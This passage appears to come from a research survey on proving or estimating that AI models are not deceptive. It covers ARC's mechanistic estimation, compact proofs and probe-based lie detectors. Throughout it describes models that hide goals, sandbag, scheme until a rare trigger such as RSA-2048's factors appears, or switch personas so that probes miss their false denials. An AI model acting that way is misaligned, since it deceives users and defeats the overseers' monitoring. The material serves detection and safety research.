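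For the four frequencies in Yip and colleagues' main network, the bounds on the relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70, while the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. They count any bound below 1 as informative, and these bounds do show that the explanation captures something about the layer. But the bounds are more than ten times the actual errors, because some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, and the researchers had no efficient way to show how much these errors cancel. The bounds also apply to the error of one calculation inside the network, which is weaker than a bound on how often the network's answers are right.

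They then trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron's input and output had the same main frequency, as the explanation requires. Most of those 100 networks also followed the rest of the pattern.

Not every small effect in the main network can be dismissed as noise. The mechanism above almost stops working for some pairs of numbers, because the differences between the scores shrink towards zero. Most neurons also carry a much weaker signal at twice their main frequency, and this signal favours the right answer for exactly those pairs. An explanation that left it out would describe most of the layer's activity but miss what makes the network reliable on its hardest inputs.

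### The obstacle to larger models

Gross said in episode 40 of AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety research, that the biggest problems for the method come from randomness. A network may contain many small numbers that average out and have no effect, but this is hard to prove for the worst case. He was advising projects that try to fine-tune networks until this noise is small enough for a proof.

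*Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*, by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross, takes this approach; Ayonrinde and Jaburi listed it as forthcoming in 2025. Researchers adjust the network until it fits the explanation, rather than refining the explanation as usual. Any guarantee would apply only to the adjusted network, so a developer would have to deploy that one, even if it had lost some abilities. Training might also remove the small signals that a network relies on for unusual inputs, as in the addition network.

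Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations, partly because the method favours explanations that are both accurate and simple. But they add that nobody knew how to get informative bounds from it for much larger models, which have more noise from superposition. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported Gross and colleagues' work, is more pessimistic. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC says it considers provable guarantees for large neural networks unworkable as a long-term goal. It values that work as a step towards methods that replace worst-case bounds with estimates.

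Gross and colleagues call scaling an open question, and argue that the answer depends largely on whether interpretability can produce faithful explanations of large models. Noise may be a separate difficulty, however, because even with a faithful explanation of what a network does, proving that everything else in it is harmless could take a lot of compute.

### A bound of 0.95 on deception

Suppose somebody overcame all this and proved that a language model avoids deception on at least 95% of inputs. Over a billion uses, that would still allow up to 50 million deceptive answers. Testing could support the same figure with 95% confidence after only 59 random tests without a failure, by the calculation behind the rule of 3, so the proof would only remove the remaining statistical doubt.

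The transformers get nearly all of the missing 5% of sequences right, but the cubic proof can't show it. For an average transformer, the proof leaves about 787,000 of the 16.8 million sequences unresolved, while the transformer gets only about 13,000 wrong.

Which cases are unresolved may not matter much for a property like accuracy, but it matters a great deal for deception. C checks groups of inputs separately, so its results also give a bound for any other distribution over the same inputs. That bound is zero if an attacker uses only unresolved inputs. Unresolved inputs are also likely to be the difficult ones. In the sub-cubic proofs, they include every sequence whose two largest distinct numbers are too close together, where one would expect mistakes.

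A developer could respond by letting the model answer only inputs the proof has resolved. This would turn the result into a claim of form (a) about a smaller set X. The restriction would be easy to apply to the transformers, because anyone can check whether a sequence's numbers are far enough apart. For a language model, the developer would need a similarly simple test for prompts, and most of what people want to ask would have to pass it.

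The method can also prove a universal claim if the bound reaches 1. For one of Wu and colleagues' example networks, the program resolved all 14,400 inputs and proved 100% accuracy. Compact proofs can therefore establish claims of form (a), at least for a network whose inputs a computer can also test one by one in a few seconds.

For deception, the scoring rule f is another problem. A program can check the answer to an addition problem because only one answer is right. Gross and colleagues' theorem works for any formally defined scoring rule, but nobody has a formal rule that recognises deception in text. The narrower rule about passing on the record of a failed test would be more practical.

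Pessimal ablation could also support claims of form (d), much as patching-robustness can. The cubic proof already contains a small example. It assumes the worst order of the first three numbers, so it shows that no reordering of them could make the transformer wrong on any sequence the proof resolves. To do the same for a suspected deception mechanism in a language model, an analyst would need a limit on how strongly the mechanism can act on any allowed input. Without a limit, almost any component could overwhelm the rest of the network.

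## Estimating rare failures from an explanation

Worst-case errors multiply from layer to layer, so ARC gives up proof but still wants to reason from a network's structure. It aims to estimate how often a network will fail, even if no test has ever produced a failure. ARC calls an account of a network that supports such a calculation a heuristic explanation, and the resulting number is a mechanistic estimate.

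### Presuming independence

Suppose a model does something catastrophic only if two conditions hold, and each holds for one input in 100,000. If the conditions are independent, both hold for one input in 10 billion, so a tester would need about 10 billion random inputs to expect to see one such case. But a million inputs would include about ten that met each condition, which is enough to estimate the two probabilities roughly and multiply them.

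If the conditions might be connected, the probability that both hold could be anything from zero to one in 100,000. A proof would have to use the higher figure, which is 100,000 times the estimate, unless it also showed that the conditions rarely coincide. Under the presumption of independence, one instead multiplies the probabilities unless there is a known reason for a connection. The estimate is revised if somebody finds one, such as both conditions depending on the same phrase in the prompt.

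Mathematicians often reason by assuming independence. For example, nobody has proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but mathematicians expect it because it would be true if primes were scattered independently at their known density. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether there could be a general framework for such reasoning.

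An estimate of this kind can be too low or too high and, unlike the rule of 3, doesn't come with a confidence level. It therefore supports only a weaker version of claim (c), that the probability of a bad output is about ε, not at most ε.

### Training against the estimate

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how a developer could use these estimates. Let D be a distribution of inputs and M(x) the model's output on input x. Let C be a catastrophe detector, which gives 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The quantity to estimate is

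E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D

which is the probability of a catastrophe. One process then searches for distributions D that make this probability high, while another adjusts the model to make it low.

Random sampling works poorly for such training because it would almost never find a rare failure to correct. But a failure that is rare today can become common when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

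A developer still has to build the detector C, which raises the problem of defining the bad event, and a model more capable than C might fool it. ARC suggests building C from a group of language models that investigate each output carefully. To estimate the failure rate, a developer could use a detector that is too slow to check every output during deployment.

People would not need to understand the explanation, because an algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate. ARC expects the explanation to be written in a formal language and to be as incomprehensible as the network, and possibly as large. This approach therefore does not need one premise of the enumerative argument, that somebody knows what every feature means.

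ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is that an estimator must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a function of 20 bits averages zero, but the function outputs 1 on each of the first hundred inputs tested. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator uses the hundred known values and keeps the estimate of zero for the other million or so inputs, which gives an average of 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. It can move to 1 only if it is given a structural argument that the function always outputs 1.

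This seems absurdly cautious for most functions. It makes more sense for a model that might recognise tests.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as random sampling, if it has a good enough explanation. *Competing with sampling* states this as the matching sampling principle. For every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is an explanation π whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, and for every tolerance ε > 0:

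1. G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)]
3. G is mechanistic.

M includes the catastrophe detector, and M's input has two random parts, a context c and a remainder x. The left side of the inequality is G's average squared error. The right side is the average squared error of an estimate made by drawing 1/ε² random samples of x for each context. If ε is 0.01, G can take roughly as long as 10,000 runs of M and has to be as accurate as an estimate from 10,000 samples.

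Without the context, there would be only one average to estimate, and π could just contain the answer. A π of limited length can't hold the answers for every possible context, so it has to include some information about how the network works.

ARC supports the conjecture with the example of a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple argument gives an expected average output of 0.5, but the actual average is 0.49, a difference that about 10,000 samples would reveal. If the difference is too large to be chance, something must explain it. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and by luck the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Given the explanation that the other 90 bits don't matter, the estimator could check all 1,024 cases.

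A good explanation is useful only if a developer can find it, so a second version of the principle requires an algorithm that builds the explanation alongside training, in at most a constant multiple of the training time. If building the explanation took as long as training, the total computation would double. ARC considers that a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

An estimator that only matches the accuracy of sampling can still miss rare failures. Suppose a failure has probability p and we draw N = 1/ε² samples. Sampling has a squared error of about p/N, while an estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of p². If p is below about 1/N, always answering zero is at least as accurate as sampling, even though it detects nothing. To be useful for safety, a mechanistic estimate has to do much better than sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every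 network would easily beat it on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit.

### Counting surprises in a tiny network

ARC also has a stricter test, which it uses to decide whether an explanation is complete. Surprise accounting adds up two quantities, measured in bits:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Correctly calling a coin toss carries one bit of surprise. Each check that an explanation relies on adds surprise if it could easily have come out differently. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) defines full understanding as a mechanistic estimate whose total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. An explanation with far more surprise than that treats many facts as separate coincidences when they presumably have a common cause.

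AlgZoo is a collection of small networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has done the most work on a family of networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and identify the position of the second largest. The smallest network in this family has two neurons and 10 parameters. It reads only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the right answer is the position of the smaller one.

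ARC built an ideal version of this network by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. After the first number, x₀, its two neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After the second, x₁, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the score for the second position is x₀ − x₁. The smaller number's position always gets the higher score, so the network is never wrong. For example, the numbers 3 and 5 give scores of 2 and −2, so the network picks the position of the 3.

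The trained network is nearly the same. The difference between its two scores is

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. They take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four of these regions, it is enough to check which of a₀ and a₁ is larger to show that the network is right. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, on either side of which the right answer changes. There, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

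The network therefore switches its answer along a line tilted slightly from the correct one, by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two regions. The network is wrong for inputs between the two lines, which together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian of the full 2π. The inputs are standard Gaussian numbers, so every direction is equally likely, and the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. ARC measured almost exactly this rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of inputs to estimate the accuracy as precisely.

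The explanation depends on the signs of all ten weights (10 bits) and on whether each of four weights is larger than 1 in absolute value (4 bits). Comparing a₀ and a₁ in the four safe regions adds 4 bits. The two near-equalities add about 11 bits each, since two unrelated numbers would agree that closely only about once in 2¹¹ tries. The total is about 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains beyond that because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about 40 bits of optimisation to make those coefficients agree, so it is fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding.

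Checking regions one by one won't work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for a 32-parameter network that takes three numbers as input. This is the largest network that ARC says it "more-or-less" fully understands.

| Neurons | Numbers read | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version | ARC's estimate compared with sampling |
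|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | Much more efficient |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | Roughly as efficient |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, using 22 neurons | No competitive estimate |

ARC has only partly explained the 432-parameter network, and the explanation falls short of an estimate. ARC found that one neuron approximately holds the maximum of zero and all the numbers before the latest one. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum. Others hold the maximum with one particular position left out. These findings inspired the hand-built version in the table, but they cover only five of the sixteen neurons. The other eleven are mostly more densely connected, and ARC has not dealt with the errors in its approximations.

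ARC considers the explanation of those five neurons incomplete because nobody can calculate the network's accuracy from it, though an interpretability researcher might present it as a success. For most of the larger AlgoZoo networks, including this one, ARC would regard even matching sampling as a major breakthrough. A language model with billions of parameters can easily find the second largest of ten numbers, so a full explanation of such a model would presumably have to cover this task and a vast number of others.

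### Rare outputs in small language models

A developer might be able to estimate rare failures without fully understanding the network. Low probability estimation is the task of estimating how often a model's output has some property when the property is too rare to measure by random sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used a harmless property, which was that the model gives its highest score to one particular token.

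"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" used eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal characters or strings of Spanish tokens, with each token chosen independently. For each combination of model and text, it used about 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities, and picked 256 tokens that were the model's top prediction between once in 100,000 times and once in a billion. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would almost always have missed the chosen token.

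Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. They draw samples from a distribution q that favours such inputs and correct for the bias by weighting each success by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's original probability and q(x) is its probability under q. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under q, each success with it counts as a thousandth of a success.

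The method closest to ARC's ideas is Quadratic Logit Decomposition. It records the activation vector just before the final scores for a sample of inputs and splits each vector into two parts, chosen so that the parts are uncorrelated across the sample. It then assumes the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Finally, it counts how many of these would give the token the highest score.

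Importance sampling and methods that extrapolate from activations both beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling generally did better. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find a bad input before it can estimate anything. Like ordinary adversarial training, importance sampling fails if the triggers are too hard to find.

The presumption of independence can fail here because uncorrelated quantities may still depend on each other. If X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then X and X² are uncorrelated, although X determines X². *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that activations contain outliers that break the assumption in this way, so Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

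They also criticise the scoring. Wu and Hilton's score depends on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

r − ln r − 1

Lower scores are better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores only 1.4. An estimate of zero makes the score infinite, and importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton solved this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer who needed the estimates wouldn't have.

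Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero, and a new method that reaches a rare event in stages. For instance, one could estimate a one-in-a-billion probability as nine successive steps that each have probability one in ten. The method uses artificial activation vectors drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the score penalised underestimates heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because of its bias. Overestimating the probability of a catastrophe may be the safer error, but the bias comes from a false assumption and might not be in the same direction in another model.

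All the extrapolation methods start from activations on a sample of inputs. Like feature dictionaries, they are therefore likely to miss a mechanism that was inactive throughout the sample. An estimator would need to start from the weights to have a chance of accounting for such a mechanism.

### Random networks and trained ones

ARC's strongest result so far is an estimator that calculates a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) present it in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which studies networks made of ordinary layers of neurons, with random weights and Gaussian inputs.

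The calculation is easy for one neuron because a weighted sum of independent Gaussian inputs is also Gaussian. If the sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average after the ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Later layers are harder because the ReLU's output isn't Gaussian. But each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, and the total is again close to Gaussian.

The researchers track the difference using cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a Gaussian. The algorithm starts with the input's cumulants, calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, and drops any above a chosen order K. In a random network of width n, the resulting squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved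 that, for networks of a fixed depth with polynomials in place of the ReLU, the best version of the algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same small error.

They also tested ReLU networks 256 neurons wide. For networks with two hidden layers, the estimator was around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and for those with four, it was 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, it started to do worse than sampling at the highest order they tried.

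For rare events, they changed the last step of a four-layer network to output whether a value exceeded 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the estimator had a relative error under 30% for events with a probability of roughly 1 in 570,000. It outperformed every other method they tried down to probabilities of nearly 1 in 57 million. This shows that reasoning from weights can estimate the probability of events far too rare to show up in sampling with the same amount of computation.

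However, a random network has no mechanism for deception or anything else. Dropping the higher cumulants works because nothing has arranged the weights to make those cumulants large. Training arranges the weights and could make them large, and Wu, Lecomte and colleagues call trained networks a key challenge. They used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates became less accurate once the weights were no longer random.

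The first step towards trained networks, described in *Competing with sampling*, is a network with one very wide hidden layer in which training adjusts only the weights after that layer. ARC reported substantial progress in 2025 but no complete solution. ARC didn't expect the cumulant method to work, because in the worst case the largest cumulants are not the low-order ones.

ARC's general idea is to divide the weights into structure that training put there and a remainder that an estimator can treat as random. ARC wants to record the structure during training because it may be impossible to find in the finished weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal overview, explains that most cryptographers believe someone could scramble any program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm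 this well, no analysis of the finished network would find it. A developer would therefore need to monitor the training run, which outsiders with only the weights can't do.

ARC admits in the overview that it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and giving it to an estimator, and that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag".

### Triggers too rare to matter to an estimate

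ARC recommends to its readers a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, about the obstacles to this plan. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi (2025) doubts that the estimates could ever be good enough. The post's test case is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, writes at least 100 words that end with "I want to kill you". A story could reach those words in so many ways that Matolcsi sees no way to estimate their total probability.

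When Matolcsi wrote this, ARC's main evidence was the language model experiment in which its approach did worse than importance sampling. The random-network result is much better evidence that mechanistic estimation can work, but it doesn't answer the ChatGPT question, which concerns a trained model writing many tokens in sequence.

A low estimate might also miss the most dangerous kind of trigger. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody is known to have found. A model could recognise the factors by multiplying them, so it could behave well until it saw them and then attempt a coup. Any distribution that people could write down today would give the right factors a probability of less than one in 10³⁰⁰. Even a perfect estimate would be so close to zero that training against it would have no noticeable effect. Matolcsi says that ARC acknowledges the problem but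 has not proposed a solution. The example shows that even a perfectly accurate estimate of form (c) cannot replace a claim of form (a).

Correlations in real inputs also make rare failures hard to estimate. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. Assuming the properties are independent gives a probability of (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, the probability is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. This correlation comes from the people who write prompts, so even a perfect explanation of the model might not include it.

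*A Mike's-Eye View* replies that a developer may learn such facts by sampling. Training has optimised the model's weights heavily, possibly in ways that fool people, but nobody has optimised how often users ask for help with homework. ARC can therefore trust samples of the inputs without trusting samples of the model's behaviour. The distinction is sensible, but samples will reveal little about combinations of properties that almost never occur. The overview also says that ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

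### Could an explanation leave out the scheming?

Suppose a model behaves well in training only because good behaviour will get it deployed. It gets the same training score as a model that would behave well anywhere. A search that selects explanations by how well they account for the score might return "the model follows its instructions", which accounts for the score as well as the real reason does and is shorter.

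An explanation of a model's behavior has to take some facts as given. A language model names Canberra as the capital of Australia because that fact was in its training text, and nothing inside the model explains why Canberra became the capital. Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities and regards them as a big unresolved obstacle for ARC. But an explanation must not take "the model is honest when asked to be" as given, because a model that appears honest could still be scheming.

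In 2026, ARC holds that only facts about the outside world, such as the location of a capital, can go unexplained. A model's honesty depends on what the model computes, so it needs a mechanistic explanation. ARC also now wants the explanation to record all the structure that training adds, so that an estimator could use it to answer many questions instead of just one about performance. If ARC could produce such a record, the record would have to include any mechanism for scheming, even one that did not affect the training score.

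This answers the objection in principle. In practice, a model trained on human text mixes facts about the world with its own methods of reasoning, and *Returning to ARC* (2026), by the organisation's executive director, lists separating the two among the goals ARC has not yet reached. The matching sampling principle also wouldn't guarantee that an estimator uses a rare mechanism. With a budget of 10,000 runs, it allows an estimate of zero for an event that happens once in a billion inputs, even if the explanation describes the mechanism that causes it.

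### Flagging good results that have the wrong cause

ARC has also considered checking individual outputs through mechanistic anomaly detection. This method would start from an explanation of why a model does well in training, and then flag any output that looks good for a different reason. For example, a coding model in training might report that all tests passed because the test log shows that they did. If it later gives the same report because of some other mechanism, the detector should flag it, even if the report looks normal.

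This would avoid the difficulty with RSA-2048, because nobody would need to foresee the trigger or estimate its probability. The detector would instead have to flag that an unfamiliar mechanism had become active when the factors appeared. It would also have to distinguish dangerous unfamiliar mechanisms from harmless ones that did not occur in training, or it would raise constant false alarms.

Matolcsi has more hope for this idea than for low probability estimation, though only as a source of useful techniques. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has managed to turn the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly put it aside while working on explaining why models do well.

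*Returning to ARC* gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. It describes ARC's programme as resting on two bets. The author thinks the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is very likely to be right, but gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. If the approach is going to fail, the author sees a significant chance that this will be clear within 6 to 12 months.

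## What searches for deception inside models have found

Most researchers who search large language models for deception use methods that take less work than explaining the whole network and might still detect deception. One convincing example is enough to show that deception is present, whatever else the researchers missed. If they find nothing, that is evidence of absence only to the extent that their search would have found deception had there been any.

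### A planted goal

Researchers can test a search for deception on a model they have trained to hide something. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a goal and refuse to confess it. The goal was to cater to the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving rank the evidence that the model had this goal among the strongest in the literature, because the model also catered to biases that its training had left out.

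Planting a goal in a model lets researchers check whether auditors have found it. But finding it in one model is one success in one attempt, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that works only 5% of the time. Later tests have used more models. AuditBench, for instance, has 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, each in models trained not to disclose it. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite it as a case in which methods that use a model's internals gave an auditing agent no measurable advantage.

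### Reading lies from activations

The most common internal detector is a probe, a small classifier trained on another network's activations. A linear probe computes

score = w · x + b

where x is the activation vector, and training chooses w and b so that lies score higher than honest statements. The researcher then picks a threshold and treats anything above it as a lie.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a well-known probe of this kind in 2025. They paired factual statements with instructions to be either honest or deceptive, cut the last five words from each statement, and trained the probe on activations from the last five remaining tokens. The cut usually removes the part that makes a statement true or false, so the probe has to rely mainly on how the instruction changed the model's state. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a threshold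 meant to flag 1% of honest ones.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe classifies a text by its average score over tokens, but the code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens from all the calibration texts. With the threshold set on averages, the same probe detected 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing dataset, down from 96%.

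### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They gave each model trivia questions that it answered correctly under a neutral prompt, adding either one of 64 prompts that induce lying or one of 64 that induce honesty. The first detector is a Goldowsky-Dill-style probe. The second, the Did-You-Lie probe, reads activations while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it has lied. The third checks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The fourth is a separate language model that reads the tested model's written reasoning. All four tended to work better on more capable models.

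A model told to lie may differ from one that has learned to lie. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained two Qwen models to have seven hidden behaviours, which produced 13 usable models. One kind treats the user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. It uses the feminine form when translating "I was very pleased" into French. Another kind deliberately does badly on maths questions in English.

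The table gives median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing gives 0.5 on both.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted / trained lies | AUROC: prompted / trained lies |
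|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.93 / 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe still scored lies the model was trained to tell higher than honest answers about three times in four, but it was barely better than guessing at classifying answers as lies or honest. Much of the problem must have been the threshold, which was set using ordinary text and no longer fell between the scores of the two groups. To correct it, a developer would need to know which answers are lies.

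The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in a prompt instead of training it into the model. This suggests that its poor result on trained models comes from the training, not the type of lie. The language model that reads the reasoning scored 0.82 on trained lies, but the comparison favours it because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

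They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that the model doesn't believe it has a particular goal. They think the detectors could more plausibly help as one of several auditing tools.

### Larger probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results in October 2026 with more data and larger probes. Their training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier. The strongest probes combine activations from six layers and many tokens. At test time, they usually add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the model answering "Yes" and "No".

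Researchers tested the probes on agents that use software tools. Some agents were instructed to carry out a hidden task as well as the user's. In 14 scenarios from a test called SHADE-Arena, the best probe identified the steps that served the hidden task with an AUROC of 98.7%. The strongest language model that read only the agent's actions reached 97.7% but used far more computation. Because the agents were told to pursue the hidden task, the test doesn't involve a model with deceptive aims of its own.

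Another test comes closer to deception that researchers did not create themselves. Models developed in China sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and Hollinsworth and colleagues collected true and false answers to 90 such questions. Every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model. A judge model from a different developer labelled the answers, and the researchers left out those with uncertain labels, which probably made the task easier.

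They also used seven of the hidden behaviours from *Did you lie?* and added one of their own. Across these eight models, the main probe's median AUROC was 90.8%, well above the 75% in the earlier study. But a much simpler method reached 91.3%. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and denying a lie, regardless of which answer it gives. For most of these hidden behaviours, the model's answer probabilities were therefore about as useful for detecting lies as its activations.

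The model that Hollinsworth and colleagues added is the most instructive one for anyone who wants to show that a model has no hidden deception. They trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. It behaves normally with free users. When the prompt identified the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of its honest answers. When the prompt identified a free user, the probe caught only 2% of the denials, the same rate at which it flagged honest answers, even though the weights were identical. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona "believes" it has no hidden goal.

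### Probes or dictionaries

Feature dictionaries have so far not proved better suited to this work than probes, even though they come with a ready-made list of candidate concepts. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discussed the comparison with the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025. According to the published summary, simple probes had beaten fancier techniques in recent experiments, and sparse autoencoders, the field's biggest bet, had not lived up to expectations.

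There is good reason to expect this result, because a probe learns from labelled examples of what it has to detect, while a dictionary may have no entry for it, or only entries that miss some cases.

But a probe needs labeled examples, so somebody has to know what to look for. A dictionary of features might reveal a danger that nobody had thought of, as Elhage and colleagues hoped. Although probes detect deception better, they are therefore less useful for an enumerative argument, because a probe that finds no deception provides no information about the rest of the network.

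### Why the scores are hard to read

Researchers need examples of strategic deception to measure how often a detector misses it. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough, and that many of the existing examples may be something else. In one test, the user says that a correct answer to a question about viruses will help them build a biological weapon, and asks for a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose to disrupt the user's plan. This would count as deception under the test's labels, but the model was probably not trying to fool the user, since it said the answer was deliberately wrong.

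Models may also recognise that a scenario isn't real. Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from the MASK honesty benchmark and asked what job their author probably had. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer, but rarely guessed either for prompts from real users. A detector that performs well on MASK may have learned to recognise a model playing along with a test.

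Training a model to act deceptively doesn't ensure that it is lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained this way and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. One earlier model was trained to assume that every user was female, but its hidden belief was so weak that it assumed a male user 23% of the time on new questions. A model might also have learned a denial by rote. A probe may therefore find no lie in these models because there is none to detect.

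Researchers can fix this by keeping only cases where the contrary belief shows up somewhere, such as in the written reasoning. But as Cooney and colleagues point out, showing that a model secretly believes something is a form of lie detection. Their test therefore leaves out lies that no existing method detects, which are the ones that would matter most for a guarantee. Hollinsworth and colleagues' hidden-goal results have the same limitation, because they also kept only lies that a monitor had found in the reasoning.

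Probes can also learn to detect something other than deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes that probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions often flag harmless fiction and role-play. They may be detecting a broad difference, such as the one between factual and creative writing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and finds that some presented as deception detectors were in effect trained to detect lies. A lie detector could fail to flag the report that omits a failed test, because that report is true.

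Liars' Bench is a collection of different kinds of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that the detectors tested on it also often fail on kinds they weren't built for, especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. A detector's score on five kinds of deception is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a sixth.

### Proving a negative

Nanda argued in May 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. He once believed it would. The argument, which many people still find persuasive, is that a capable deceptive model can say whatever its testers want to hear but would have more trouble faking its internal processes, so only an inspection of those processes can be trusted. Nanda accepts that such a model can tell testers what they want to hear, but he objects that people who make the argument judge the flaws of behavioural tests more strictly than those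 of interpretability, which include superposition and errors in feature dictionaries.

Nanda's main example is the difficulty of proving a negative. An analyst who finds no deceptive mechanism may have missed one, and it is unclear whether understanding 90%, 99% or even 99.99% of the model would be enough. He doesn't expect high reliability from behavioural tests either, at least for AI systems far more capable than people, and he recommends combining several imperfect methods. He adds that a new way of training models, or large numbers of AI researchers, could change these conclusions. He told Wiblin that even "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful".

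A short calculation shows how much a clean result is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and a detector catches a fraction t of deceptive models and wrongly flags a fraction f of honest ones. After a clean result, the odds of deception are

(0.1 / 0.9) × (1 − t) / (1 − f)

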